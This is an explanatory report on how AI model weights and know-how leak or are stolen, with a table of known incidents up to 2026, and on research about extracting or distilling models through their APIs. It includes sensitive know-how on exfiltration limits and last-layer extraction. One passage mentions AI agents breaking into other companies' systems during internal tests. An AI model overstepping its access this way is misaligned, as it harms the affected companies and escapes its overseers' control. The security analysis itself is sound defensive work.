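Strict limits on outgoing data restrict how many customers a company can serve. Brown and colleagues assume that a typical user who receives only text gets ten pages a day, or about 30 kilobytes. At that rate, a link of 1 megabyte per second could serve nearly three million users. The SL4 limit of 5 per cent a year would be enough for about 6,400, and for far fewer if they wanted images or video. The company could run many separate installations, each with its own allowance, but a thief who got into several of them could take a different part of the file from each. This may be why RAND's experts disagreed so strongly about these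 limits. Some called them extremely useful, while others thought them both ineffective and ruinous for legitimate use.

The limits also don't help against someone who carries the weights out of the building on a disk, which is why the higher security levels ban electronic devices near the machines. Brown and colleagues also suggest hiding a watermark in the weights. This could help the owner prove where a suspicious model came from, though it would not bring a stolen model back.

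### What a thief still needs

Stolen weights are useless without chips to run them. A 1.4-terabyte model has about 700 billion weights if each takes up two bytes. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the thief needs 18 of them just to hold the model. In practice the thief needs 24, because H100s usually come in servers of eight. At an assumed rental price of $3 an hour per chip, 24 chips cost about $1,700 a day.

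The opportunist in RAND's scale, with a budget of $10,000, could run the model for less than six days. A crime syndicate with $1 million could run it for about 19 months. Storing each weight in half a byte shrinks the file to 350 gigabytes and usually reduces a model's ability only slightly. The model then fits on a single server, and the opportunist could run it for 17 days.

So the hardware is a real obstacle for individuals but only a modest one for organised criminals, at least if they want the model only for their own use. Serving thousands of users would take many more chips. The thief also needs engineers who can work out the model's architecture, write software that splits the calculations across many chips, and repair any damage from compression. A group of ten hackers may have nobody with these skills. If the thief rents chips, the cloud company might also notice what they are being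 used for.

A state has few of these problems. It can use its own data centres and engineers, or those of its national AI companies, and it can run the model in secret for years. It also has less need to compress the model, since it can carry out the theft slowly.

A small group that steals a model's weights but lacks the chips to run it can publish or sell the file. Somebody with enough chips can then run the model.

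### Know-how is harder to contain

A rival can learn how to build an equivalent model even if the weights are perfectly guarded. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues apply RAND's method to what they call algorithmic insights, the techniques and design knowledge that make AI systems better or cheaper. Between 2012 and 2023, better techniques halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, so a rival who obtains them early can save a great deal of money.

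The study lists 44 attack vectors, most of them from the 2024 report. It adds six that matter mainly for knowledge, such as drawing information out of staff in conversation, approaching former employees, and reading a screen over someone's shoulder. Twenty experts contributed through the workshop, half of them in person. They were most worried about human intelligence gathering, including from employees who accidentally reveal information at conferences or social events.

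Weights can be kept on a few guarded machines, and the size of the file slows down a thief. An insight is harder to protect because it may exist in code, documents, chat messages and dozens of people's heads at the same time. Some insights are also very short. The participants thought that even one as important as the transformer, the design behind today's language models, could leak through a casual conversation at a party. Limits on outbound data can't prevent that kind of leak.

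Brass-Gershovich and colleagues propose five levels of protection that build on the levels for weights. The first two are mostly good ordinary practice. From the third level on, the main principle is compartmentalization, dividing up knowledge so that few people have a complete picture. At the top two levels, this could involve isolated buildings, government-style vetting and restrictions on researchers' travel and communication. Researchers normally make progress by talking to each other, so these measures would probably hinder a company's work more than securing a weights file would.

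A thief with stolen weights can run the model at once, but someone with a stolen training method still needs chips, data and skilled staff to train a model. The method can also improve every model they build afterwards, and a recall can't stop them from using it. Leaked know-how doesn't count as weight theft when calculating how long a recall denies people a capability, but it may shorten the time until somebody else offers an equal model.

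### Judgement without data on attempts

Experts can identify the routes to the weights, the missing defences, and roughly who could exploit the gaps. That is enough to tell a company at SL2 that it should worry about its own staff, but not to estimate how often thefts will succeed, which also depends on how often attackers try. If each attempt has a 5 per cent chance of success, one attempt a year gives a 5 per cent risk, and ten independent attempts give about 40 per cent. RAND estimates that the most capable states can each mount more than 100 operations of the SL4 type a year, but nobody outside those governments knows how many of these operations target AI companies.

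The absence of known thefts is also weak evidence. National security experts told RAND's researchers that the vast majority of the major state attacks they knew of had never become public. If only one theft in five becomes public, the chance of hearing of none over two years is 96 per cent when thieves succeed at a rate of 0.1 a year, and still 67 per cent at a rate of 1 a year. Two years without a known theft would therefore barely help to distinguish a well-protected industry from one that loses about one model a year. If every theft became public, the two chances would be 82 and 14 per cent, and two years without a known theft would be quite reassuring.

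Better data would have to come from the companies and governments that see the attempts. The experts Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked sharing threat intelligence and incident reports second in importance, after a national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI. Companies could also publish more about their own tests. RAND expects companies at SL4 to regularly try to steal their own weights, and the results would show how often a skilled team succeeds.

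## Known leaks and thefts

Outsiders have obtained AI companies' weights, code, designs and logins, but only weights let them keep running a model after its owner shuts it down. Leaked code or designs may help a rival build something similar. An unauthorized login no longer gives access to a model once the owner shuts it down. The table lists the main public incidents up to early December 2026.

| When | What escaped | Through whom | What the owner could do afterwards |
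| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| October 2022 | NovelAI's image models and source code | An intruder | Remove some copies |
| 2022–2023 | Google's designs for AI data centres | An employee | Help to prosecute him |
| March 2023 | Weights of Meta's LLaMA | Probably an approved researcher | Remove some copies |
| Early 2023 | Technical discussions at OpenAI | An intruder | Nothing about what the intruder had read |
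| January 2024 | Weights of a Mistral model, "miqu" | A customer's employee | Trace the leak |
| March 2026 | Source code of Anthropic's Claude Code | Anthropic, by mistake | Remove some copies |
| April 2026 | Use of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview | A contractor | Cut off access |
| October 2026 | Some of Anthropic's business records | Outside researchers | Cut off access |

### Leaks of weights

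An intruder got into the code repositories of NovelAI, a subscription service for writing stories and generating pictures, on 6 October 2022, three days after it began offering its image models. The Wikipedia entry copied at iiab.live describes a leak of source code, and the models' weights were soon circulating on file-sharing networks too. NovelAI had made these models by training Stable Diffusion, whose weights anyone could download, on anime-style drawings.

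Hobbyists then blended the leaked weights with other image models, which can be as simple as averaging the corresponding numbers. The blend is a new file that doesn't match the original, so the owner can't find it by searching for exact copies. GitHub (2022) added a takedown notice about NovelAI to its public archive on 30 November, almost eight weeks after the breach, by which time many other models had already been derived from the leaked one. GitHub gave owners of the affected repositories a chance to make changes before it disabled anything.

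Meta's language model LLaMA leaked without a break-in. Meta announced it on 24 February 2023 and, as CyberScoop reported, offered the weights to researchers it approved case by case. One week later, someone posted a BitTorrent link to the files on the forum 4chan, according to The Verge's *Meta's powerful AI language model has leaked online* (2023). Someone also proposed on Meta's GitHub page that the company add the link to its instructions. Nobody has publicly identified the leaker. Apart from Meta's staff, only approved researchers were supposed to have the files, so the leak probably came from one of them or from someone they had shared the files with.

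Meta continued to approve researchers and sent takedown requests to GitHub and Hugging Face, where users had posted copies of the weights or tools for downloading them. The requests made the weights harder to find on those two sites, but Meta could do little about the copies on BitTorrent.

Within about a week of the LLaMA leak, the programmer Georgi Gerganov had published software that ran the smallest version on a laptop. A few days later, researchers at Stanford University released Alpaca, a version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions for less than $600, using 52,000 examples generated by an OpenAI model. They soon withdrew their online demonstration because of its cost and its false and harmful answers. But they had already published the training data and code, so anyone with a leaked copy of LLaMA could recreate Alpaca. Vicuna, another model derived from LLaMA, was published only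 as the differences between its weights and LLaMA's, to respect Meta's licence. The differences are useless alone, but anyone with the leaked weights could add them to produce Vicuna.

In June 2023 US senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Meta chief executive Mark Zuckerberg about the leak. They criticised the company for restricting the model so little, and asked how it had assessed the risks beforehand and what it was doing to limit the damage. The letter had no visible effect on Meta's policy, and six weeks later the company released LLaMA's successor, Llama 2, for almost anyone to download.

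It is hard to say how much harm the leak did. The security researcher Jeffrey Ladish expected "loads of personalized spam and phishing attempts". But criminals could also write phishing messages with other models, and after July 2023 they could get a better model from Meta itself.

In January 2024, an anonymous user posted a language model called miqu-1-70b on Hugging Face, and a link to it appeared on 4chan. The Decoder reported that it equalled or beat Mixtral, the best model Mistral had published, in most of the first tests, and that on one benchmark only GPT-4 did better. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, then confirmed in a statement quoted by VentureBeat that the model was Mistral's and that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early-access customer had leaked it. Mistral had made it by retraining Llama 2 so that the company could quickly start working with a few customers.

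The leaked file had a watermark, which presumably helped Mistral to trace it. It was also a quantised copy, which stored each weight less precisely to save space, but users soon converted it into a form suitable for further training and made new versions. Mensch left a comment suggesting that the poster might consider crediting Mistral, and didn't demand that Hugging Face remove the model. Mistral would presumably have been less relaxed if the leak had involved its best model rather than an old one.

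None of the three owners managed to end other people's use of its weights. However, these cases differ from the theft of a leading closed model, because NovelAI was a small company with a modified version of a public model, and Meta and Mistral had given the files to outsiders themselves.

### Stolen know-how

Early in 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and copied details of its technology from a forum where employees discussed their work. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models, according to The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024), a reprint of the New York Times story that revealed the intrusion. OpenAI told its staff in April 2023 but did not tell the public or, as Fortune (2024) reported, the FBI. SecurityWeek's *Hacker Stole Secrets From OpenAI* reports the company's reasons,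 which were that the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners and seemed to be a private individual with no known link to a foreign government.

After the intrusion, Leopold Aschenbrenner, an OpenAI technical program manager, sent the board a memo arguing that the company was doing too little to stop foreign governments from stealing its secrets. OpenAI dismissed him in spring 2024 and has denied that the memo was the reason.

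The best-documented theft took place at Google. The US Department of Justice press release *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage* describes how the software engineer Linwei Ding uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential documents to his personal cloud account between May 2022 and April 2023. The documents covered Google's custom AI chips, its networking hardware, and the software that joins thousands of chips into one supercomputer. Meanwhile, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of a Chinese start-up, and then founded his own Chinese company. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

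According to the original indictment, Google found these uploads only in late December 2023, 19 months after the first of them, when it learned that Ding had presented himself as the head of a company at an investor event in Beijing. The documents were also tiny compared with a model. As plain text, 2,000 pages come to about 6 megabytes, less than 1/200,000 of the size of a 1.4-terabyte weights file. Through a channel limited to 400 kilobytes an hour, the documents would take 15 hours to transfer and the full weights would take centuries.

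A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August the judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out the espionage convictions because prosecutors hadn't shown that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). He upheld the trade secret convictions. Chhabria wrote that the evidence showed a theft that was "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

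Each trade-secret count carried up to ten years in prison. Ding received one day short of a year, plus two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution, as Miller (2026) reported in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*. He is appealing. In October the US government also sanctioned five Chinese entities. China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026) lists them as Ding's company, the investment firm MiraclePlus, and three partnerships connected with that firm.

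These penalties may deter other employees, but a court cannot make people forget a chip design. The case is also a poor guide to what a professional spy could do. A feeble and disorganized thief went undetected at Google for 19 months, so a careful one might have lasted longer, at least when stealing documents.

### Leaked code and unauthorized access

At the end of March 2026, a packaging error by Anthropic exposed the source code of Claude Code, its programming assistant, according to an entry in the OECD's incident database, *Anthropic Faces AI Model Theft by Chinese Firms* (2026). A security specialist quoted in CPO Magazine put the leak at about 512,000 lines of code, with switches for 44 unreleased features. GitHub users cloned the code more than 8,000 times despite mass takedowns, The Decoder reported.

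Claude Code runs on the customer's computer and sends requests to a model on Anthropic's servers. The leak didn't include that model's weights, so Anthropic can still switch the model off. Competitors could learn from the code or connect it to a different model, which might help them catch up, but the code can't do Claude's work by itself.

In April 2026 a few people in a private chat group gained access to Claude Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it. Anthropic had limited the model to about 40 companies because it was so good at finding security flaws. Mozilla said it had used the model to find and fix 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) relays Bloomberg's account in *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos*. One member of the group worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group combined that member's access with information from an earlier breach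 at Mercor, an AI training company, to guess where the model was. They reportedly didn't use it for cyberattacks, but they used it continuously and still had access when Bloomberg published its story later that month.

Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorized access to its Mythos model through a supplier's systems. It had found no evidence of any effect on its own core systems, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model*. The word "leaked" in some headlines is misleading, because nobody has reported that the unauthorized users obtained the weights. Anthropic could have ended their access by closing that route or suspending the service, but it couldn't take back any answers they had saved.

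David Lindner, the chief information security officer of Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that if a random online group could get in, the model had "already been breached by China". His worry is reasonable, but it's a guess. The episode is good evidence that a state could get some use of a restricted model, since thousands of people at the approved companies probably had access and any of them could be careless or take a bribe. It is much weaker evidence that a state could get the weights, because none of those people needed the weights to use the model.

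In October 2026, researchers from a company called Cathedral used AI agents to find a way into Anthropic's business systems in less than 12 hours. *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that the way in was through third-party software. *Internal system access path found in under 12 hours* (AiSeek, 2026) reports that the researchers reached meeting notes, pay details and internal messages. Anthropic said that they did not reach source code, weights or customers' conversations, that its monitoring had detected some of the activity before Cathedral told the company, and that it closed the access the same day. Anthropic's statement doesn't show how much it would have noticed without Cathedral's report.

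### Has anyone stolen a leading closed model?

No one is publicly known to have stolen the weights of a leading model that its developer kept private. The newsletter headline *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) refers to events in July 2026 in which models broke into other companies' systems during internal tests, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face, not to stolen copies of the models.

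One explanation is that security has held. Companies have guarded weights more closely than most of their other secrets. In December 2023 Jason Clinton, Anthropic's chief information security officer, told VentureBeat that he spent almost half his time protecting "that one file" containing the model's weights. The known intrusions fit this explanation, because the people who got into OpenAI's forum and Anthropic's business systems apparently didn't reach any weights. But the companies themselves are the source for that, and neither intruder is known to have been after the weights, so the intrusions may not have tested the security around them.

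The other explanation is that someone, most likely a spy service, has succeeded and kept quiet. Outsiders could attribute a sudden improvement in a rival's models to good research or distillation. Mistral's watermark was useful only because someone had posted the file, and an owner can't examine a model that stays inside an intelligence agency. The owner may also have missed the theft, or may have noticed it and said nothing. OpenAI told its staff about the intrusion into its forum more than a year before it was reported in the news.

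How much can be inferred from the lack of reported thefts therefore depends on the kind of thief. Suppose that criminals and hobbyists steal leading models at random times, on average one a year, and that nine in ten of these thefts become public because the thief posts the file, sells it or demands a ransom. The chance of hearing about none of them in four years is about 3 per cent. If spies steal models at the same average rate but only one theft in 20 becomes public, the chance is 82 per cent. Someone who started with even odds between an average of one theft a year and no thefts at all should now put the chance of such regular thefts at about 3 per cent for criminals and 45 per cent for spies. These rates are invented, and the answer for spies depends almost entirely on the starting odds, but the difference between the two groups seems robust. It is fairly safe to conclude that amateurs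 and ordinary criminals haven't been stealing the best models, but the lack of reports is almost no evidence about whether states have.

It's also possible that few people have seriously tried. For most purposes, a thief could download a decent open-weight model or, as companies have reported, open fraudulent accounts and collect a closed model's answers. If this is why no thefts are known, past experience is a poor guide to the next few years, because models that can find thousands of software flaws are more tempting targets than the chatbots of 2023. Sella Nevo, a co-author of RAND's study of weight security, told VentureBeat in 2023 that he wasn't worried about the models of that time, but thought companies were "not on track" to protect later ones from the attackers who would want them.

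### The people who already have the file

LLaMA and miqu, unlike NovelAI, both seem to have leaked through people the owner had trusted with the weights, or through someone close to them. This pattern is partly due to enthusiasts posting the models they leak in public, which makes their leaks more likely to become known than thefts by spies. These three cases are therefore not good evidence that insiders are a bigger danger than hackers.

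The risk of a leak still depends heavily on how many people have a copy. If each person independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak is 2 per cent with 20 people and 63 per cent with 1,000. RAND's proposed limit for SL3 corresponds to the 20-person case, while Meta's research programme was closer to the 1,000-person case. OpenAI said in October 2023 that it shared the weights of its unreleased models with only one outside company, Microsoft. But even one partner can add many people who are able to copy the file, and any of them could leak it.

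## Experiments on copying a model through its public interface

Someone who can only send requests to a model may still try to copy it. They might want a copy that behaves like the original on every input, which *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) calls fidelity. Or they might settle for accuracy, meaning a copy that does a particular kind of work equally well. Accuracy is enough to defeat a recall, because someone who wants a withdrawn model's hacking ability doesn't need the copy to match the original at other tasks.

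*A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes recovering a model's parameters from imitating its behavior. Researchers have fully recovered the parameters of only very simple models, while imitation has improved a lot since 2023.

### Recovering parameters

In 2016 Amazon, Google and others let customers upload data, trained a simple model on it, and charged for predictions. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, showed that customers could work out the models from the predictions. Many of these models used logistic regression, which gives the probability that something is true of an input:

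*f*(*x*) = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−(*w*·*x* + *b*)))

Here *x* is a list of *d* numbers describing the input, and the secret parameters are the *d* weights in *w* and the constant *b*. The services returned the probability itself, to many decimal places. The logarithm of *f*/(1 − *f*) equals *w*·*x* + *b*, so each prediction gives one linear equation. After *d* + 1 predictions, the customer has as many equations as unknowns and can solve them by ordinary algebra.

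Tramèr and colleagues trained models in their own accounts and then copied them by sending queries. Copying two logistic regressions on Amazon took 650 and 1,485 queries, and at most two and a half minutes each. Copying two decision trees, which sort inputs by a series of simple questions, took 1,150 and 4,013 queries on the BigML service. All four copies agreed with the originals on every input tested. When the researchers assumed that a service returned only its conclusion, without the probability, they could still match several kinds of model on more than 99 per cent of inputs, but they needed up to 100 times as many queries.

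Nobody can solve for all the parameters of a large language model in this way. There are billions of them, arranged in many layers with non-linear steps in between, so the model's answers don't give simple equations. Earlier methods for copying small neural networks also required changing the input by tiny amounts to see how the output changed, which isn't possible when the input is words.

The last layer is an exception, because all it does is multiply. Before a language model picks its next token, it has boiled the text so far down to a list of *h* numbers. The last layer multiplies this list by a matrix *W* to get a score for each of the *l* tokens in the vocabulary:

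*z* = *W* *g*(*p*)

In this formula, *p* is the prompt, *g*(*p*) is the list of *h* numbers, and *z* is the list of *l* scores. The vocabulary is much larger than *h*. For example, in the biggest of Meta's original LLaMA models, *h* is 8,192 and the vocabulary has 32,000 tokens.

An observer can work out the size from this difference. Suppose *h* were only 2. Each list of scores would have 32,000 entries, but it would always be a mixture of the same two columns of *W*. After seeing two different lists, an observer could build every later one by mixing those two. In general, *h* different lists are enough to build all the others, so the observer can find *h* by counting how many lists it takes before new ones are just mixtures of earlier ones. Carlini and colleagues tested this on six open-weight models, where they could check the answer, and were off by at most one in five cases. In the sixth,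 they got 757 for a model with an official size of 768, and found that the model used only 757 dimensions.

The collected lists also reveal *W*, up to multiplication by an unknown invertible *h* by *h* matrix *G*. Since *W* *g* equals (*WG*)(*G*⁻¹*g*) for any such *G*, *W* and *WG* can produce exactly the same scores, and an outsider can't tell which one the company uses.

In early 2024, commercial APIs did not return full lists of scores, but they returned enough information for Carlini and colleagues to reconstruct them. With OpenAI's permission, the researchers recovered the last layer of two small, old models, ada for about $4 and babbage for about $12. They also found the size of two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo. OpenAI confirmed the sizes and asked the researchers not to publish them. The researchers did not extract the whole last layer of those two versions, but estimated that doing so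 would cost between $2,000 and $8,000.

The last layer is a small part of a model. In the largest LLaMA, it has 262 million of 65 billion parameters, or 0.4 per cent, which isn't enough to run the model. Carlini and colleagues saw "no obvious methodology" for getting at a second layer. OpenAI and Google still changed their APIs to block the technique or make it more expensive. According to *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026), many other providers have since restricted the token probabilities they return. *JudgeStealer* (2026) still used the last-layer result, by then more than two years old, as its example of stealing weights through an API. This is weak evidence that no one has published a way to go deeper. A provider that recalls a model therefore probably doesn't need to worry that customers have reconstructed its weights.

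### How distillation works

Imitation ignores the teacher's parameters and trains a different model to give similar outputs. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean described the classic version in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015), and it uses the teacher's full probabilities. At each position in a text, the teacher gives every possible next token *v* a probability *P*(*v*), and the student gives it a probability *Q*(*v*). Training adjusts the student to reduce the loss

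−Σ *P*(*v*) log *Q*(*v*)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The loss is lowest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's.

A customer of a closed model usually sees only the token that the teacher actually wrote. If that token is *y*, the loss is just

−log *Q*(*y*)

which is the same loss that developers use when they train a model on text written by people. Some researchers would call this imitation and keep the word "distillation" for the version with probabilities, but companies and governments use it for both.

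Suppose the text so far is "The capital of Australia is", and the teacher gives Canberra 90 per cent, Sydney 6 per cent and everything else 4 per cent. A student trained on the full probabilities learns all of these at once. A student trained on text sees only "Canberra" and would need many answers to the same prompt to learn how often the teacher gets this wrong. If the teacher picks its tokens according to its probabilities, the text loss equals the full loss on average, so training on text moves the student in the same direction but with more noise. For a 500-token answer and a vocabulary of 100,000, the student gets 500 tokens instead of 50 million probabilities.

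An embedding model turns a piece of text into a long list of numbers that a search engine can compare with the lists for other texts. Commercial embedding models have to return these numbers, which makes them easier to imitate. *Can't Hide Behind the API* (2024) describes imitating embedding models from OpenAI and Cohere for less than $300 in total. Cohere's was easier to imitate, probably because the imitating model started from the same type of model as Cohere's own.

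A copier limited to text can make up for some of the missing information by getting more informative text. A reasoning trace shows the student model how to break a problem into steps, which a bare answer does not, so providers now tend to hide traces or show customers only summaries.

The teacher can also grade the student's answers. In reinforcement learning, the student writes several answers to a question, each answer is scored, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Ordinary software can check a sum or run a program, but scoring an essay or a research plan takes judgment, which a strong closed model can provide. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI and Anthropic, warns that copiers also ask the closed model to explain its scores, which gives them more reasoning to train on.

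Grading fixes a weakness of plain imitation. A student trained on the teacher's text has only seen what follows the teacher's sentences, but in use it has to continue its own, including mistakes the teacher would never have made. When the teacher grades the student's own attempts, the student gets practice at recovering from its own mistakes. The teacher has to be available throughout this training, so a recall would interrupt it unless the copier had already trained a substitute judge on the teacher's verdicts. *JudgeStealer* is about copying that judging ability.

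### The first imitators

Stanford's Alpaca, the version of LLaMA trained on 52,000 examples from an OpenAI model, provided early but limited evidence that imitation was easy. In blind comparisons with the OpenAI model, Alpaca won 90 to 89. But the judges were the five students who had built it, and most of the test questions were everyday requests such as writing an email.

For *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues trained models with 1.5 billion to 13 billion parameters on between 0.3 million and 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's answers. Crowd workers rated about 70 per cent of the best imitator's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. But on tests of factual knowledge, coding and general problem solving, the imitators closed little or none of the gap between the original LLaMA and ChatGPT. Starting from a larger base model improved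 the imitators far more than adding imitation data, which made little difference.

The imitation models had picked up ChatGPT's confident, well-organised style, and the crowd workers mistook this for ability. Imitation may even have done harm, since a model trained to answer questions beyond its knowledge in a confident tone learns to make things up. Gudibande and colleagues did find one kind of imitation that worked. When they trained a model on ChatGPT's answers to a narrow set of factual questions, it got noticeably better at questions of that type.

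In 2023 there was good evidence that someone copying a closed model could get a narrow skill from it, but that broad ability had to come from the base model.

### Students that learned to reason

In January 2025, the Chinese developer DeepSeek published its reasoning model R1, along with six smaller models that it had trained on R1's output. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a training set of about 800,000 samples. Roughly 600,000 were reasoning problems, filtered to keep correct and readable solutions, and the rest covered tasks such as writing and answering factual questions. The smaller models were Qwen and Llama models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, and DeepSeek used only ordinary training on text.

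For comparison, DeepSeek also trained the same 32-billion-parameter Qwen base model by reinforcement learning alone, for more than 10,000 steps, without any of R1's answers. The table gives the percentage of problems each model solved.

| Test | Reinforcement learning alone | Trained on R1's answers | R1 itself |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AIME 2024 (competition maths) | 47.0 | 72.6 | 79.8 |
| MATH-500 (easier maths) | 91.6 | 94.3 | 97.3 |
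| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 55.0 | 62.1 | 71.5 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 40.2 | 57.2 | 65.9 |

The distilled model scored higher than the model trained by reinforcement learning on all four tests. It closed more than three quarters of the gap between that model and the teacher, R1, in competition maths, and a bit less than half in science. The student came fairly close to R1 with about a twentieth of its 671 billion parameters.

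Two things limit what this result shows. DeepSeek was copying its own model, so it had every trace in full and nobody was trying to stop it. Reinforcement learning could also do better than DeepSeek's run suggests. In March 2025 Alibaba released QwQ-32B, another 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, and reported 79.5 per cent on AIME after more extensive reinforcement learning, though it said little about the data it had started from. I think distillation saved DeepSeek a lot of effort, rather than giving the student model abilities it could not have gained otherwise.

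In *s1: Simple test-time scaling* (2025), Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues used far less data. They started with 59,000 questions and picked 1,000 that were difficult, varied and well written. For each question, they collected a reasoning trace and an answer from Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, which showed its reasoning openly at the time. Training Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on these examples took 26 minutes on 16 H100 chips, which would cost about $20 at $3 per chip-hour.

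The student solved 8 of the 30 AIME problems before this training and 15 after it. It solved 17 when the researchers made it think for longer before answering. Training on all 59,000 questions let it solve 16, so the other 58,000 added almost nothing. The choice of questions mattered more, since training on a random 1,000 let it solve only 11. With just 30 problems, a difference of one or two could easily be luck. The rise from 8 to 15 is less likely to be luck, and the student also improved on the larger maths and science tests.

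For *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025), Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues at Apple trained many students, from 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters, on teachers of different strengths. Distillation beat ordinary training when a teacher already existed and the student's budget of data and computing was limited. With a large enough budget, ordinary training caught up. If the developer also had to train the teacher, and would use it for only one student, ordinary training was better. Someone copying a model through an API doesn't have to train the teacher, so this is the favourable case for distillation. A small student sometimes learned less from a much stronger teacher than from a moderately strong one. The students were trained from scratch on the teachers' full probabilities, so the exact numbers don't carry over to someone who collects text to improve an existing model.

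### Why the results changed

Training on 150 million tokens from ChatGPT achieved little in 2023, yet s1 needed only about 5 million tokens from Gemini. Three things had changed by the time of s1.

The biggest difference was probably the base model. Meta trained the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA on about 1 trillion tokens, while Alibaba trained Qwen2.5 on up to 18 trillion, including a lot of maths and code. Since 1,000 examples seem too few to teach competition maths, Qwen2.5 had probably already learned most of what it needed, and the traces probably taught it to use that knowledge by working slowly, checking its steps and trying again after a mistake. On this view, s1 is consistent with what Gudibande and colleagues said about base models, and imitation looks more powerful only because newer base models have more ability to bring out.

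The data also got better. The 2023 imitators learned largely from ordinary chatbot conversations, which contain few hard problems, while DeepSeek and the s1 team selected hard problems. DeepSeek could throw away wrong solutions because a computer can check the answers to maths and programming problems.

Finally, the 2025 student models had reasoning traces, which also let them use more computation on each question. A model that writes 5,000 tokens of working before it answers has many more chances to catch an error than one that answers immediately.

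The tests also changed. The 2023 study relied partly on factual questions, which a model can't answer by careful reasoning if it doesn't know the fact. Its result may well still hold for knowledge. Someone who wanted to copy the teacher's rare facts would have to ask about them one by one.

### How much the traces matter

*DistillGuard* (Jiang, 2026) tested the effect of removing the reasoning from a teacher model's answers before training a student on them. The teacher was Qwen3-14B, the student was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and the training set had 10,000 prompts, of which 3,000 were in maths, 3,000 in programming and 4,000 of other kinds. The student scored 67.8 per cent on MATH-500 when trained on the complete answers and 31.4 per cent when trained on the same answers without the working. In programming, removing the explanations made no real difference, presumably because the code already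 contains most of the reasoning.

I doubt the drop in maths proves that the working carries most of the value. Alibaba had reported 75.5 per cent for this student, before any distillation, on the larger set of problems from which MATH-500 comes. If that figure is comparable, even the student trained on complete answers gained nothing in maths. The student trained on bare answers seems to have learned to give answers without the working it could already produce. The experiment shows that bare answers are poor training material, but it doesn't show how much a good trace can add.

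OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published in November 2026, has more relevant evidence. OpenAI trained students on coding and defensive security tasks, giving some the teacher's exact reasoning and others high-level summaries of it. According to O'Shei's *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (2026), the students with exact traces did better after ordinary training followed by a little reinforcement learning. This comparison matters commercially because many customers now see summaries. OpenAI had an interest in this result because it was explaining why it hides its traces, but the earlier experiments would also lead one to expect it. O'Shei, a software blogger, objects that customers pay for the reasoning tokens and need to see them to notice when an agent is going wrong.

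### Coding agents

An agent that repairs software reads some files, runs a command, looks at the result and decides what to do next, perhaps dozens of times. A student model can learn from a record of the whole process. Much of the useful information in that record is in the actions, which a provider can't hide from a customer whose own computer carries them out.

For *SWE-smith* (2025), Yang, Lieret and colleagues automatically generated thousands of software bugs, had Claude 3.7 Sonnet try to fix them, and trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen coding model on about 5,000 successful runs. The Qwen model then solved 40.2 per cent of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bugs from public projects. Anthropic had reported 62.3 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The tests that come with each bug showed which runs had succeeded, so the researchers could select them without any help from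 Anthropic.

The most recent claims about agents come from the companies. Anthropic reports in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) that its own research found "significant uplift" from distillation in agentic work and tool use, coding and data analysis, and logical reasoning, with fewer exchanges than the real campaigns had collected. Those campaigns ranged from hundreds of thousands of exchanges to more than 150 million, so it is unclear whether a copier needs a few thousand or many millions. Anthropic doesn't say which models it trained or how much they improved.

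I would trust the direction of this claim, because the results from *SWE-smith* and the R1 students support it, but nobody knows how large the effect is. A weak student has a lot to gain from a frontier teacher, while a developer that is only a few months behind has less to learn and needs harder examples. *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, a post in the language-model newsletter Interconnects, makes a related argument that the smallest of the campaigns Anthropic disclosed in February 2026 probably had a negligible effect on the developer's next model.

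### What passes to the student

A student can pick up things that its training data hardly mention, and miss things that are central to the teacher's character.

Yu, Mamidanna and Gorlla (2026), in *What a Distilled Model Inherits From Its Teacher*, tested whether distillation passes a teacher model's censorship to its students. Their company, CTGT, sells AI to financial firms and wanted to know whether American models could safely learn from a Chinese one. The teacher was DeepSeek V4 Flash, and the students were versions of gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model. Across 76 pairs of questions, the teacher was 45 points more censored on topics sensitive in China than on matching questions about other subjects. The students got better at financial reasoning but were no more censored than the original gpt-oss.

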